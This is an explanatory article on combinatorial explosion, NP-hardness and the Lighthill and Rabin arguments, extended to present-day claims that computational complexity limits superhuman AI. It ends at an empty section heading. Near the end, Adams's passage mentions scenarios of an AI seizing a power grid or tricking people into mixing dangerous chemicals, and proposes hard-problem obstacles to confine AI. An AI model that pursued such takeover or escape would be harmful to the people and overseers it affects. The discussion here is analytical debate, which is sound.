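# Combinatorial explosion and the argument that computational complexity limits advanced AI

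## Combinatorial explosion and intractability explained

Combinatorial explosion is the growth, usually exponential, in the number of possibilities a search has to cover as a problem gets larger. A salesman can visit five cities in 120 different orders, and fifteen cities in more than a trillion. Many tasks that seem to need intelligence, such as playing chess, proving theorems and drawing up timetables, involve searches that grow this way, and for half a century people have argued that machines will therefore not master such tasks in general. In the 1970s, the British applied mathematician James Lighthill and the computer scientist Michael Rabin both concluded that the explosion defeats general-purpose problem solvers. The present-day complexity argument is that computational complexity, the amount of computing work a problem inherently requires, keeps any AI from greatly exceeding human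 capability. Judging either claim requires a few ideas from computer science, chiefly the difference between a search that is long because the method is crude and a problem that is hard for every method.

In *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*, an early survey of the field published in 1961, Minsky pointed out that any problem with a reliable test for a correct answer is in one sense trivial, because an exhaustive search will eventually find a solution if one exists. He added that such a search takes far too long for any serious problem.

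### The size of a search tree

A search tree is a diagram of choices. Its root is the present situation, and each branch from the root is a possible move that leads to a new situation with branches of its own. If every situation has b possible moves (the branching factor) and the search looks d moves ahead (the depth), the bottom row of the tree has b^d situations, called leaves.

Chess has an average branching factor of about 35, according to Marsland (1986), in *A Review of Game-Tree Pruning*. A ply is one move by one player, so a search ten plies deep covers five moves by each side and reaches 35^10 leaves, or about 2.8 × 10^15. A computer that examines a billion positions a second needs 32 days to search them all. An eleventh ply multiplies the time by 35, to three years, and a twelfth takes it past a century.

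A computer a thousand times faster would finish the ten-ply search in 46 minutes, but in the original 32 days it would search only about two plies deeper, one extra move for each player. In general, multiplying the speed by s adds only log s / log b plies to the depth, which in this case is log 1000 / log 35, or about 1.94.

Minsky estimated that all the paths through checkers contain some 10^40 move choices, and all the paths through chess some 10^120. He wrote that even a parallel computer built from every particle in the galaxy would take impossibly long to work through the choices in chess, and concluded that hardware alone would not be enough.

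### A better method against a faster machine

A different way of searching might also help. The standard example is alpha-beta pruning, which Edwards and Hart (1963) described in a short MIT memo, *The α-β Heuristic*. Suppose a program is choosing a move for White and has established that move A guarantees a score of 5. It turns to move B, and the first reply it examines for Black leaves White with 3. Black could play that reply, so B is worth at most 3 to White and cannot beat A. The program can skip Black's other 34 replies to B, and everything beneath them, and still return the same move and score as a full search.

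The saving depends on the order in which the program looks at moves. If it happens to look at the best move first everywhere in the tree, the number of leaves it must examine falls from b^d to 2b^(d/2) − 1 when d is even. Edwards and Hart illustrated this with a tree of three branches and four plies, where 17 of the 81 leaves suffice. For chess at ten plies the formula gives about 1.05 × 10^8 leaves, a tenth of a second's work in place of 32 days. (The usual shorthand, b^(d/2), gives about 5 × 10^7 and a twentieth of a second; it drops the factor of two.)

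| Depth in plies | Leaves in a full search | Time at a billion a second | Leaves with ideal alpha-beta | Time at a billion a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.8 × 10^9 | 1.8 seconds | 8.6 × 10^4 | 0.09 milliseconds |
| 10 | 2.8 × 10^15 | 32 days | 1.1 × 10^8 | 0.1 seconds |
| 12 | 3.4 × 10^18 | 107 years | 3.7 × 10^9 | 3.7 seconds |
| 20 | 7.6 × 10^30 | 240 trillion years | 5.5 × 10^15 | 64 days |

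At a depth of ten plies, pruning speeds up the search as much as a computer 26 million times faster would. At twenty plies, the equivalent computer would have to be more than 10^15 times faster. The advantage grows with depth because pruning halves the exponent, while a faster machine divides the work by the same factor at every depth.

Even with ideal pruning, growth is still exponential, since b^(d/2) equals (√b)^d. The pruning in effect lowers the branching factor of chess from 35 to about 6, which only delays the explosion. Ideal pruning is also unattainable, because it requires trying the best move first in every position, and a program that could already identify that move would not need to search. Real programs have to guess which moves to try first. They start with captures because, as Marsland explains, the refutation of a bad move is often a capture. They also try early any move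 that has just refuted a similar line.

Such a guess is a heuristic, a rule that shortens a search in many instances but is not guaranteed to do so in all of them. Minsky required a heuristic program to work well on a variety of problems, but would excuse it for failing on some. With alpha-beta, a bad guess only slows the search, but other heuristics can lead to a wrong answer. A program can shrink the tree much further by dropping unpromising moves altogether, but Marsland thought this kind of pruning unreliable because it can discard the one move that matters.

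### Problems, instances and running time

The discussion so far has covered particular methods. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them, covers all possible methods, which requires more strictly defined terms.

In complexity theory, a problem is a general question with infinitely many cases, called instances. An example is the travelling salesman problem: given a list of cities, the distances between them and a maximum length, is there a round trip through every city that is no longer than the maximum? Each instance has its own cities, distances and maximum length. The size of an instance, n, is roughly the length of its description, measured here by the number of cities.

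An algorithm's worst-case complexity is the time it needs on the hardest instance of each size. Its average-case complexity is its average time on instances drawn from a given probability distribution. The two can differ enormously, and an average-case figure is meaningful only if the distribution is specified.

Running time grows polynomially with input size n if it stays below a constant times some fixed power of n, such as n^2 or n^3, and exponentially if it grows like 2^n. At a billion steps a second, an algorithm that takes n^3 steps solves an instance of size 60 in a fifth of a millisecond, while one that takes 2^n steps needs 36 years. At size 100, the times are a millisecond and 40 trillion years.

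Euclid's method finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers in at most about five divisions for every decimal digit of the smaller one, so two 400-digit numbers take at most about 2,000 divisions. By contrast, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* notes that nobody could find the prime factors of some 400-digit numbers today, even with all the world's computing equipment. Every method yet found for factoring on ordinary computers is slow, but nobody has proved that factoring must be.

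Computer scientists treat polynomial time as the mark of an efficient algorithm, and they call a problem intractable if no polynomial-time algorithm solves all its instances. They draw the line there partly for convenience, because switching from one conventional computer design to another changes running times by at most a polynomial factor and so doesn't move a problem across the line. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2011) adds that polynomial algorithms have so often turned out to be usable in practice, and exponential ones unusable, that his colleagues became comfortable equating polynomial time with efficiency. He also acknowledges the objection that an algorithm taking 1.00000001^n steps would be faster than one taking n^10000 steps on any input that would arise in practice.

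Intractability is a much weaker condition than undecidability. A problem is undecidable if no algorithm, however slow, answers every instance correctly, so extra time or speed doesn't help. In the 1930s Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that determining which formulas of first-order logic are valid, a problem posed by David Hilbert, is undecidable. Whether a given statement has a proof of at most n symbols is decidable, since a computer can check all 2^n strings of bits (in a simple encoding). Aaronson remarks that for n = 1000, the universe will have decayed into black holes and radiation long before the computer is done. Whether a much faster method exists is an open question.

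### P, NP and NP-hardness

P is the class of problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions an algorithm can check in polynomial time. The letters stand for "nondeterministic polynomial", not "non-polynomial". The travelling salesman problem, which asks whether there is a tour within a given length, is in NP because adding up the distances in a proposed tour is quick. A completed Sudoku grid is also quick to check. Satisfiability, another problem in NP, asks whether some assignment of true and false to the n variables of a logical formula makes the formula true. There are 2^n possible assignments, but checking any one of them is quick.

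Trakhtenbrot (1984) notes in *A Survey of Russian Approaches to Perebor (Brute-Force Search) Algorithms* that the definition guarantees a short check only when the answer is yes. A good tour proves that a good tour exists, but nobody knows of a comparably short proof, for maps in general, that none exists.

Every problem in P is also in NP. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same, so that every problem with quickly checkable solutions is also quickly solvable. Nearly all complexity theorists assume that the classes differ, but no one has proved it.

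Researchers can compare the difficulty of problems without knowing whether P equals NP by using reductions. A reduction from problem X to problem Y is a polynomial-time translation that turns each instance of X into an instance of Y with the same answer. Any fast algorithm for Y then gives a fast algorithm for X, so Y is at least as hard as X. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP.

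Cook's *The Complexity of Theorem-Proving Procedures* showed in 1971 that every problem in NP can be translated into satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false values makes a logical formula true. For any problem in NP, there is a machine that guesses a solution and checks it in a polynomial number of steps. Cook showed how to write a formula that describes the machine's whole run. Each statement such as "at step t, square s of the tape holds this symbol" has its own variable, and other variables record the machine's internal state and the position of its reading head. The formula's clauses ensure that the variables describe a run that starts from the given input, follows the machine's rules and ends in "yes". Some assignment satisfies the formula exactly when some guess passes the check, so a fast algorithm for satisfiability would give a fast algorithm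 for every problem in NP. Leonid Levin reached an equivalent result independently in Moscow, and in 1972 Richard Karp showed that many well-known combinatorial problems are also NP-complete.

Cook stated explicitly that he had not proved a lower bound on the time needed to solve satisfiability, but his theorem is evidence that the problem is hard. In 1971 he reported that he could not show that testing for primes is as hard as satisfiability, and Karp listed linear programming, the task of satisfying a system of linear inequalities, among important problems in NP not known to be complete. Both problems later turned out to be in P, linear programming in 1979 and primality testing in the early 2000s. The lack of a known fast algorithm is therefore weak evidence that a problem is hard. NP-completeness is stronger evidence, because a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would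 yield one for all of them, and decades of work on scheduling, routing, logic and circuit design have not produced such an algorithm.

### What an NP-hardness theorem rules out

An NP-hardness result means that if P differs from NP, no algorithm solves every instance of the problem exactly in polynomial time. Most disputes about what complexity implies for AI arise because one side leaves out one of the qualifications in that statement.

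An NP-hardness theorem describes the worst case because it concerns algorithms that must solve every instance. It remains true even if an algorithm is fast on nearly all instances of practical interest and slow on a few contrived ones. Some restricted versions of hard problems are provably easy. Cook observed that his problem is in P when each group of terms in the formula has at most two members, but is as hard as the general problem when groups can have three. For satisfiability in general, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports algorithms that take exponential time in the worst case but polynomial time on average or on a large share of practical instances. Experiments must determine how far this extends. NP-hardness does not imply that typical instances are easy, either, and much of the cryptography on the internet depends on the belief that suitably chosen factoring instances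 are hard.

Even when a problem is hard to solve exactly, an approximate answer is often good enough. Suppose a museum wants to post guards at the junctions of its corridors so that every corridor has a guard at one or both ends. Finding the smallest number of guards is NP-hard. A quick alternative is to pick any unguarded corridor, post guards at both its ends, and repeat until every corridor is guarded. Any solution needs at least one guard for each corridor picked, so this procedure never uses more than twice the minimum. Many NP-hard problems, though not all, have approximations with a similar guarantee.

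"Polynomial time" describes how an algorithm's running time grows as the input size n increases without limit, so it doesn't determine the running time at any given size. An algorithm that takes 2^(0.000001n) steps counts as exponential, yet it takes only 2 steps at n = 1,000,000. In the travelling salesman problem, trying every order of 20 cities means checking up to 2.4 × 10^18 tours, which would take 77 years at a billion per second. A method that Richard Bellman published in 1962 stores the best routes through smaller groups of cities and reuses them. This reduces the work to roughly 2^n × n^2 steps, which takes under half a second for 20 cities at the same rate. The method is still exponential and would need about 130,000 years for 60 cities, so whether it is practical depends on the number of cities.

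Chess is an extreme case because the ordinary game has only one board size. Complexity theorists can classify a generalised chess on n-by-n boards, because it has infinitely many instances, but no theorem about growth with n limits how well a machine can play on the usual eight-by-eight board. Minsky's figure of 10^120 measures the work required by exhaustive search, which is only one method of playing.

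## What Lighthill and Rabin concluded in the 1970s

In 1972 the Science Research Council, the main funder of university science in Britain, was receiving more and more applications to fund work in artificial intelligence. Its chairman wanted an opinion from outside the field and asked Lighthill, a Cambridge professor known for his work on fluids. Lighthill's survey forms the first part of the *Lighthill Report* (1973). The rest consists of comments by the psychologist Stuart Sutherland and three other scientists, including Donald Michie, who founded Britain's oldest AI research group, at Edinburgh.

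Lighthill described his survey as a highly personal view he had formed as a lay person in two months of reading and of talking and writing to researchers. The survey contains no theorem and no estimate of how fast any particular search grows.

Lighthill approved of automation aimed at practical tasks and of computer models of the brain and mind, but he condemned the research that lay between them. He called this research "building robots", though he also included chess programs, programs that converse in English and general problem solvers. These projects came closest to aiming at general intelligence, and he thought they had failed.

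### Two claims about search and knowledge

Lighthill singled out researchers' failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion as a general cause of the field's disappointments. He described the explosion as an obstacle to any system that organises itself around a large knowledge base, the store of facts a program draws on, because the number of ways to group the facts grows explosively with the size of the store. For example, ten facts can form 252 groups of five, and a thousand facts can form about 8 trillion.

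Lighthill's clearest case was theorem proving. In the 1950s and early 1960s, researchers had hoped to use general procedures from mathematical logic, which will eventually find a proof of any provable formula. Lighthill reported that the people most involved now said combinatorial explosion rapidly cancelled out any advantage from faster computers. The arithmetic of search trees supports this explanation, since a computer a thousand times faster can search only about two plies deeper in chess.

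Lighthill's other claim was that the intelligence in successful programs was really the programmer's. These programs relied on heuristics, a word he used in his own sense to mean a large store of knowledge taken from human experience of the problem. He therefore thought the need for such knowledge "a serious setback to more extreme versions of the AI philosophy". In chess, people had worked out the evaluation function, the formula that scores a position, and the computer contributed only speed and reliability. He similarly credited human expertise for DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements.

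Lighthill was right that combinatorial explosion makes search without knowledge hopeless, but this counts against general AI only if people have to supply the knowledge that shortens a search. His conclusion would not apply to a program that worked out its own heuristics, though he saw little prospect of such a program. Programs that learned to recognise words from more and more speakers seemed feasible to him only for a vocabulary about as small as the ten digits, and nobody at the time considered learning programs applicable to computer chess. These were observations about the programs of 1972, and he offered no argument that later ones could not do better.

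### Lighthill's judgements and his forecast

The survey covers many tasks, and Lighthill did not blame the explosion for every failure.

| Task | Judgement in 1972 | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Handwriting | Recognition "appears completely out of reach" | None, though even printed characters had proved surprisingly hard |
| Speech | Success only with very limited vocabularies; large sums "wholly wasted" on ordinary speech | The explosion, for programs that learn from many speakers |
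| Translation | Enormous spending, very little useful result and poor prospects | A program needs detailed knowledge of whatever the text is about |
| Theorem proving | A disappointment after the optimism of the 1950s | The explosion |
| Chess | Experienced amateur standard; masters win easily | Programs depend on human skill in judging positions |
| Conversation about toy blocks | A remarkable success that would not extend to wider subjects | The explosion |
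| Coordination of hand and eye | Negligible hope of approaching human levels | Computing time and engineering complications |

Terry Winograd, a doctoral student at MIT, wrote the conversation program, which answered questions and carried out commands about blocks on an imaginary table top. It had revived some researchers' optimism. Lighthill explained in a long postscript that he did not share this optimism, because the program needed a large computer and very sophisticated programming just to converse slowly about a handful of objects.

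He also complained that workers in the field had publicised predictions that failed badly. Conventional engineering had meanwhile produced an automatic landing system for aircraft that performed better than human pilots, with a certified failure rate below one in ten million. He thought problem solving was of little use without emotions and relationships, because a purely intellectual machine could not identify which problems were worth solving.

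Lighthill expected AI to split apart over the next 25 years. Automation and brain modelling would each advance by moving closer to its own field of application, while the general work between them lost prestige and then money. He reported that students of the subject generally agreed it was unrealistic to expect, within the 20th century, highly general systems that could learn and handle a large knowledge base. No such system had appeared by the end of the century, but programs that learn from data have since overturned several of the judgements in the table.

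Lighthill refused to speculate beyond 2000, so he did not claim that general AI is impossible. He came closest to that claim when he remarked that ingenious software might never be able to simulate the brain's capacity to organise itself.

### Replies from AI researchers

John McCarthy, who had founded the AI laboratory at Stanford, was irritated to see the explosion presented as news. His *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* said that the field had recognised the problem from the beginning, and that "heuristic" usually meant a device for reducing it. The record supports him, since Minsky had dismissed exhaustive search in 1961 and Edwards and Hart had described alpha-beta pruning in 1963. By 1970, Minsky and Papert were devoting a chapter of *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* to why they studied knowledge and learning rather than theorem proving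 or tree searching. McCarthy conceded that some people had briefly expected too much of general-purpose heuristics for proving theorems.

Lighthill probably did not coin the phrase "combinatorial explosion", although the philosophers Dean and Naibo credit him with it in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty* (2024). He wrote of "the combinatorial explosion" as if readers might already have met it, and reported that theorem-proving researchers gave it as the reason for their disappointment. Sutherland, who wrote his reply only a month after the survey, used the phrase without any sign that it was new to him. The idea was at least a decade older than the report.

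Sutherland considered the combinatorial explosion Lighthill's only serious argument against basic research in AI. He agreed that nobody could search all the paths through a large problem, and said that AI would be a dull subject if anyone could. He thought it didn't matter that people supplied the heuristics, because a good heuristic expressed a deep understanding of a subject in a form that made its problems easier to solve. One purpose of the research, in his view, was to find out how to express understanding in that form.

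He was more cautious about whether programs could develop their own heuristics. He admitted that no solution was in sight, but pointed out that nobody could prove that one was impossible. He called Lighthill's doubts about very large knowledge bases "almost an act of faith".

The Cambridge computer scientist Roger Needham mostly sided with Lighthill, but he asked whether any general principles govern the use of heuristics, a question the survey had neglected. He knew of one, a theorem by Hart, Nilsson and Raphael about finding the shortest path through a network using estimates of the remaining distance. If no estimate is too high, their method always finds a shortest path. On a road map, the straight-line distance to the destination is never too high, and a computer can calculate it for every town. This is a small counterexample to Lighthill's statement that such a program requires stored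 human estimates of how near each point is to the goal. People still had to think of using straight-line distance, but the rule works on every map. Needham doubted that there were many more such principles to find.

Lighthill's survey acknowledged leading American researchers, but Michie complained that Lighthill had only read their papers and had not asked for their views, even though the American effort was at least twenty times the size of the British one. He also thought that Lighthill had mistaken the equipment for the subject. In his view, AI used robots and chess programs as aeronautics uses wind tunnels, to test theories. As evidence that general theory was developing, he listed theorems about heuristic search, methods for pruning search trees, and programs that formed new concepts from examples. McCarthy prepared a similar case for a televised debate with Lighthill in June 1973.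 His *Outline of Debate Presentation* (1973) defined AI as the study of intellectual mechanisms apart from their applications and from how brains realise them, and objected that the report did not consider this possibility, even to reject it.

McCarthy disputed Lighthill's account of how chess programs worked. He argued that programs usually made mistakes because they had not examined a line of play, and less often because they had misjudged the final position, so the choice of which branches to search mattered more than the evaluation function. He could not set a deadline for master-level play, but said that he would be disappointed if programs were no better by 1978, when he would also lose a £250 bet. The Scottish player David Levy had wagered in 1968 that no computer would beat him in a match within ten years. McCarthy lost the bet in 1978, when Levy defeated the leading program, Chess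 4.7, by 3½ points to 1½, losing one game.

These replies show that AI researchers had not overlooked the combinatorial explosion. They are much weaker against Lighthill's claim about human knowledge, which fairly described most of the programs that worked in 1973.

The Lighthill report caused a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and at the research council, and the effect lasted almost a decade. Research continued, but the next attempt at a major national effort began only with a meeting in September 1982. The meeting's findings led to the AI part of the government's Alvey Programme.

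### The Fischer-Rabin theorem

Lighthill had generalised from the programs of his day, whereas Michael Rabin had a mathematical result that covered every possible program for a certain task. He drew out its implications in *Theoretical impediments to artificial intelligence* (1974), a five-page paper for a computing congress in Stockholm.

The task is to decide which sentences of Presburger arithmetic are true. Presburger arithmetic is the theory of the whole numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on with addition but no multiplication. Its sentences can contain "and", "or", "not", "for every number" and "there is a number". For example, "for every x there is a y such that x = y + y or x = y + y + 1" means that every number is even or odd. The language cannot express well-known open questions such as Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

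The Polish logician Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1930 that an algorithm can decide whether each such sentence is true. In 1954 Martin Davis programmed the algorithm on a computer with a memory of 1,024 words. His was probably the first theorem-proving program. Dean and Naibo recount that researchers soon found Presburger's method and several refinements of it unusable even for very simple sentences.

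Fischer and Rabin (1974), in *Super-Exponential Complexity of Presburger Arithmetic*, proved that no method can remove the difficulty altogether. There is a constant c greater than zero such that every correct decision procedure, for every sufficiently large n, takes more than 2^(2^(cn)) steps on some sentence of length n. If c were 0.1, the bound would be about 4 billion steps for a sentence of 50 symbols and about 2 × 10^308 for one of 100.

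The proof depends on the fact that short sentences can describe extremely long computations. Rybalov (2007), in *Complexity of Presburger Arithmetic*, sets out the steps. The language has no multiplication sign, but a formula can define multiplication over a limited range, and can extend that range cheaply. Suppose that a formula expresses xy = z for all x below N. Every number x below N^2 can be written as x₁x₂ + x₃ + x₄, where all four parts are below N. Multiplying y by x then reduces to multiplying by the parts:

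xy = x₁(x₂y) + x₃y + x₄y

A trick with "for every" allows the new formula to contain the old one only once, so each extension squares the range while adding a fixed amount to the formula's length. If the range starts at N = 2, then after n extensions the formula has a length proportional to n and works for every x below 2^(2^n).

A further device extends multiplication to much larger numbers, so that a single number can record a computer's whole run. A sentence can then describe the run, much as Cook's formula describes the run of a machine that guesses and checks. But here a sentence with a length proportional to n can state that a given program halts within 2^(2^n) steps. Any procedure that decided all such sentences much faster than that would lead to a contradiction. A programmer could write a program that uses the procedure to check whether it will itself halt within the limit and then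 does the opposite, running past the limit if the answer is yes and stopping at once if the answer is no.

The theorem is stronger than an NP-hardness result because it does not rest on an unproved assumption such as P ≠ NP. Fischer and Rabin also proved it for nondeterministic procedures, which in effect always guess right, and the same bound applies to the length of the shortest proof from any complete set of easily recognised axioms. A correct guess at the solution to an NP problem can be checked quickly, but guessing correctly does not help here because the proof itself is too long. The blog post *proving that proving is hard* (2010) makes this point about a companion theorem for the real numbers, where some true sentences have no proof shorter than exponential length. Human mathematicians could not write out such proofs either, so the theorem gives people no advantage over machines.

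### From some sentences to most sentences

Rabin drew a much broader conclusion, in a passage that Dean and Naibo quote before defending an updated version of the argument. He wrote that the results "point to the possibility" that theorem-proving programs inherently perform badly. He meant any general-purpose prover, whether for first-order logic, for all of propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or" and "not") or for all statements of even a very elementary part of mathematics. He expected that for rather short sentences it would "very often, perhaps even almost always" be impossible in practice to find a proof or settle the question.

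The theorem guarantees only that there is at least one hard sentence at each large length, and a program might settle every other sentence of that length immediately. It also applies only to procedures that decide every sentence correctly, not to a program that sometimes gives no answer. "Almost always" is a conjecture about average-case complexity, and making it precise would require specifying how the sentences are chosen.

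The theorem also doesn't support the word "short". The bound applies only above some unstated length, and c could be very small. If c were 0.01, the bound would be only 4 steps for a sentence of 100 symbols and would not reach 4 billion until the sentence had 500 symbols.

Albert Meyer, a computer scientist at MIT, addressed a related objection in a lecture at the 1974 International Congress of Mathematicians. The objection was that theorems about infinite collections of sentences have no practical importance, because people care about only a finite number of sentences. Meyer (1975), in *The Inherent Computational Complexity of Theories of Ordered Sets*, answered that the proofs often yield estimates for sentences of particular lengths. His example was WS1S, a richer decidable theory that covers both whole numbers and finite sets of them. Any logic circuit that can decide the truth of every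 WS1S sentence of 616 symbols needs at least 10^123 operations. Such a circuit would fill the known universe if its components were the size of a proton.

Meyer's result shows that impossible demands can arise at lengths people write, since 616 symbols is about the length of a short paragraph. However, it concerns a different theory from Rabin's and, like his result, applies to a device that handles every sentence of the given length. It does not establish how many of those sentences are hard.

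Rabin had no comparable theorem for propositional logic, only the indirect evidence that NP-completeness provides. Meyer noted that nobody had proved any nontrivial lower bound on the time needed to decide propositional sentences, and he considered this the most important open problem in the theory of computation.

Presburger arithmetic soon proved more useful than "almost always" would suggest. Programs that check other programs for errors have to establish many simple facts about whole numbers, and Reddy and Loveland wrote in 1978 that this need had revived interest in the theory. Cooper had built an improved version of Presburger's procedure into a program verifier, and others were working with restricted parts of the theory. Such procedures could settle many of the sentences that arose in checking programs, which were very different from the ones Fischer and Rabin constructed to encode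 enormous computations.

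## The present argument that complexity limits superhuman AI

Most people who argue from complexity today claim less than Lighthill and Rabin did. They expect machines to reach human level eventually, and some expect machines to surpass it, but they deny that a machine could then reach something like unlimited intellectual power. A minority make the stronger claim that today's methods cannot produce a human-level system. Which of these claims a critic makes depends on what they consider computationally hard.

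| What is hard | What follows, according to the critics | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| The tasks a superintelligence would need to perform | No godlike powers and, in a bolder version, no large advantage over people | Human-level AI and at least some superhuman AI |
| Designing a more intelligent mind | No runaway growth in intelligence | Superhuman AI that arrives gradually |
| Building or running AI with present methods | No human-level system by those methods | Human-level AI built in some other way |

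### Why the theorems carry weight

Lighthill judged the programs of 1972, and better programs overturned several of his judgements. A hardness theorem cannot be refuted this way because it covers every algorithm, including those nobody has thought of yet. If P differs from NP, even a superintelligence has no polynomial-time method that solves every instance of the travelling salesman problem exactly. A faster conventional computer would not change this.

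Exponential growth also limits how much a large advantage in computing increases the size of the problems a machine can solve. If the best algorithm for a task takes 2^n steps, a machine a million times faster than its rival can handle instances only about 20 units larger in the same time, such as size 80 instead of 60. Someone who thinks that most important tasks are like this, and that solving slightly larger instances is only slightly more useful, can expect even an enormously fast machine to do little better than people.

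### Tasks that are hard for every solver

In *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), the Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh included complexity among six arguments against a technological singularity. He defined the singularity as the point at which a machine can redesign itself and its intelligence starts to grow exponentially, soon exceeding human intelligence by orders of magnitude. He concluded that such runaway growth is improbable, but said he still expected superhuman AI in 30 or 40 years.

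Walsh argues that even exponential improvement in machines cannot overcome the difficulty of some problems. If computers double in speed every two years, the largest instance solvable with an algorithm that takes 2^n steps grows by one unit every two years. With an algorithm that takes 2^(2^n) steps, going from size 5 to size 6 requires 32 doublings, or 64 years, and the next unit takes another 128 years. No increase in speed makes an undecidable problem solvable.

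He conceded that much of complexity theory concerns the worst case, and that much of AI uses heuristics on problems that are intractable in the worst case. But he argued that the quality of heuristics also has fundamental limits, so even a superhuman intelligence that accepts approximate solutions will fail on some classes of problems.

Walsh gave no example, but the travelling salesman problem provides one. Suppose a map shows n cities and direct roads between some of them. Deciding whether a round trip can visit every city exactly once using only those roads is NP-complete. Now assign a distance of 1 to each pair of cities with a direct road, and 1,000n to every other pair. If such a round trip exists, the shortest tour has length n. If it doesn't, every tour is longer than 1,000n. A fast algorithm that always found a tour within 1,000 times the length of the shortest one would therefore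 reveal whether the round trip exists, so there is no such algorithm unless P equals NP.

This supports Walsh's answer, but it is another worst-case result. The distances in the example are also unlike those on a real map, where going through a third city is never shorter than the direct route. When distances follow that rule, fast algorithms can guarantee a tour at most one and a half times as long as the shortest. Walsh was right that good heuristics are hard to find for some classes of problems, but he did not show that those classes include the tasks a superintelligence would need to perform.

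Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's first chief technology officer, argued that the hardness of some computational problems will keep creating work for people. In his London lecture *The Myth of The Innovation Menace*, Myhrvold (2018) recalled that "computer" was once a job title, and that NASA still employed people to calculate by hand in the 1960s. Machines took over the arithmetic, yet NASA now employs far more programmers, mathematicians and computational physicists than it ever did human computers. Faster machines had brought harder problems within reach, and people were needed to work out efficient ways of solving them. He saw no end in sight to this work, because theorists have shown that some mathematical problems will always be challenging or impossible for computers.

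He then extended the point from mathematics to intelligence, which he called "a huge constellation of tasks of widely differing complexity". He said machines would do more and more of these tasks better than people, while others would remain elusive for some time. He went further in *What the History of Math Can Teach Us*, a shorter version for a Scientific American blog, where he predicted an expanding universe of human work "well outside the reach of automation". But Myhrvold also said in the lecture that machines smarter than humans would come one day, though not in the foreseeable future, and in 2025 GeekWire quoted him as saying "I think we'll get there" about human-level intelligence.

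The theorems do not support Myhrvold's conclusion about jobs, because a problem that is intractable for computers is not necessarily easy for people. People contribute by finding better algorithms, and the theorems don't rule out AI systems doing the same. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their AI systems had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT, the version of satisfiability with three terms in each group, takes exponential time in the worst case. Researchers had not independently verified the proofs when NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reported them. A month later, the mathematical consultant John D. Cook (2026) wrote in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that a simpler refutation had appeared. If the proofs are right, AI systems have begun to do the work at the boundary of hard problems that he expected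 to keep people employed.

### Hardness as a technical term

Keith Adams, who says he first came into contact with AI safety advocates in 2013, when he was starting Facebook's AI laboratory, bases his whole case on complexity theory. Adams (2026), in *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is*, objects that arguments about superintelligence rest on a word with no technical definition, so nobody can prove theorems about intelligence or calculate bounds on what it can do. Abbreviations such as AGI (artificial general intelligence) and ASI (artificial superintelligence) sound more precise but are just as vague. Hardness, by contrast, has an exact meaning that does not depend on how clever the solver is.

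Adams notes that cryptographers already protect secrets by making any attacker solve a hard problem, and he suggests building obstacles around AI in the same way. Even without such obstacles, he expects naturally occurring hard problems to confine an AI just as they confine people. His examples are the travelling salesman problem, satisfiability and the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items that a bag with a weight limit can hold. He complains that debates about superintelligence usually go straight to whether the machine could seize a power grid or trick someone into mixing dangerous chemicals, without first defending the assumption that it would have godlike computing powers.

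He admits that P ≠ NP is unproved, although he says that all serious researchers believe it. As Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* explains, the new 3-SAT algorithms behind the claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis would leave P versus NP unresolved. A running time such as 2^(√n) is faster than the hypothesis allows but still slower than any polynomial. The episode does show the risk of treating a widely used hardness assumption as settled.

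Adams's comparison with cryptography is weaker. Cryptographers choose their instances to be hard, whereas a delivery company or a drug designer has to solve whatever instances arise. Adams says hard problems occur often enough in natural settings to limit AI, but he gives no measurements of how hard those instances are, and the NP-completeness of the general problem does not show this.

Adams's complaint about the word "intelligence" also limits his own conclusions, because without a measure of intelligence he cannot use a theorem about hardness to work out how far a machine might surpass people. He argues against godlike powers and does not estimate the size of any smaller advantage. He acknowledges that he has no exact way to convert results in cryptography into results in AI safety. His practical aim is to raise the standard of proof for extreme measures, such as nationalising the industry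 or banning branches of computing research. He published the essay on the website of Pebblebed, an investment firm that may have a financial interest in that debate.

The forum post *Many Common Problems are NP-Hard, and Why that Matters for AI* draws a more modest conclusion from the same premise. It argues that finding optimal answers to NP-hard tasks will always take a lot of computation unless P equals NP, so AI designers should find out which of their tasks are NP-hard before deciding how to allocate computing resources. That advice is compatible with AI far more capable than any person. The post's only overstatement is that NP-hard problems require exponential time, since P ≠ NP implies only that they cannot be solved in polynomial time.

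Researchers who take superintelligence seriously also accept the premise. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) list complexity theory among the fundamental limits on superintelligence in *From AGI to ASI*, a report mainly by Google DeepMind staff. Other limits on their list include the speed of light and the time that physical experiments take. They add that complexity bounds often describe the worst case, and that approximate solutions often perform well with far less computation. They also warn that it is hard to tell from these limits whether a superintelligence could, for example, cure ageing. They think AI is unlikely to level off at or near human intelligence, at least if one counts large groups of AI systems working together.

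*Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, 2025) makes the stronger-sounding claim that logic and dynamical systems place "strict bounds on algorithmic intelligence". The bounds come from incompleteness, which leaves some mathematical statements unprovable in any given consistent system, and from chaos, which limits how far ahead anyone can predict with imprecise measurements. Ganguly claims no new theorem about either. Neither limit concerns the running time of algorithms, and a bound on all algorithmic agents need not be near human ability.

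### Minds that are hard to improve

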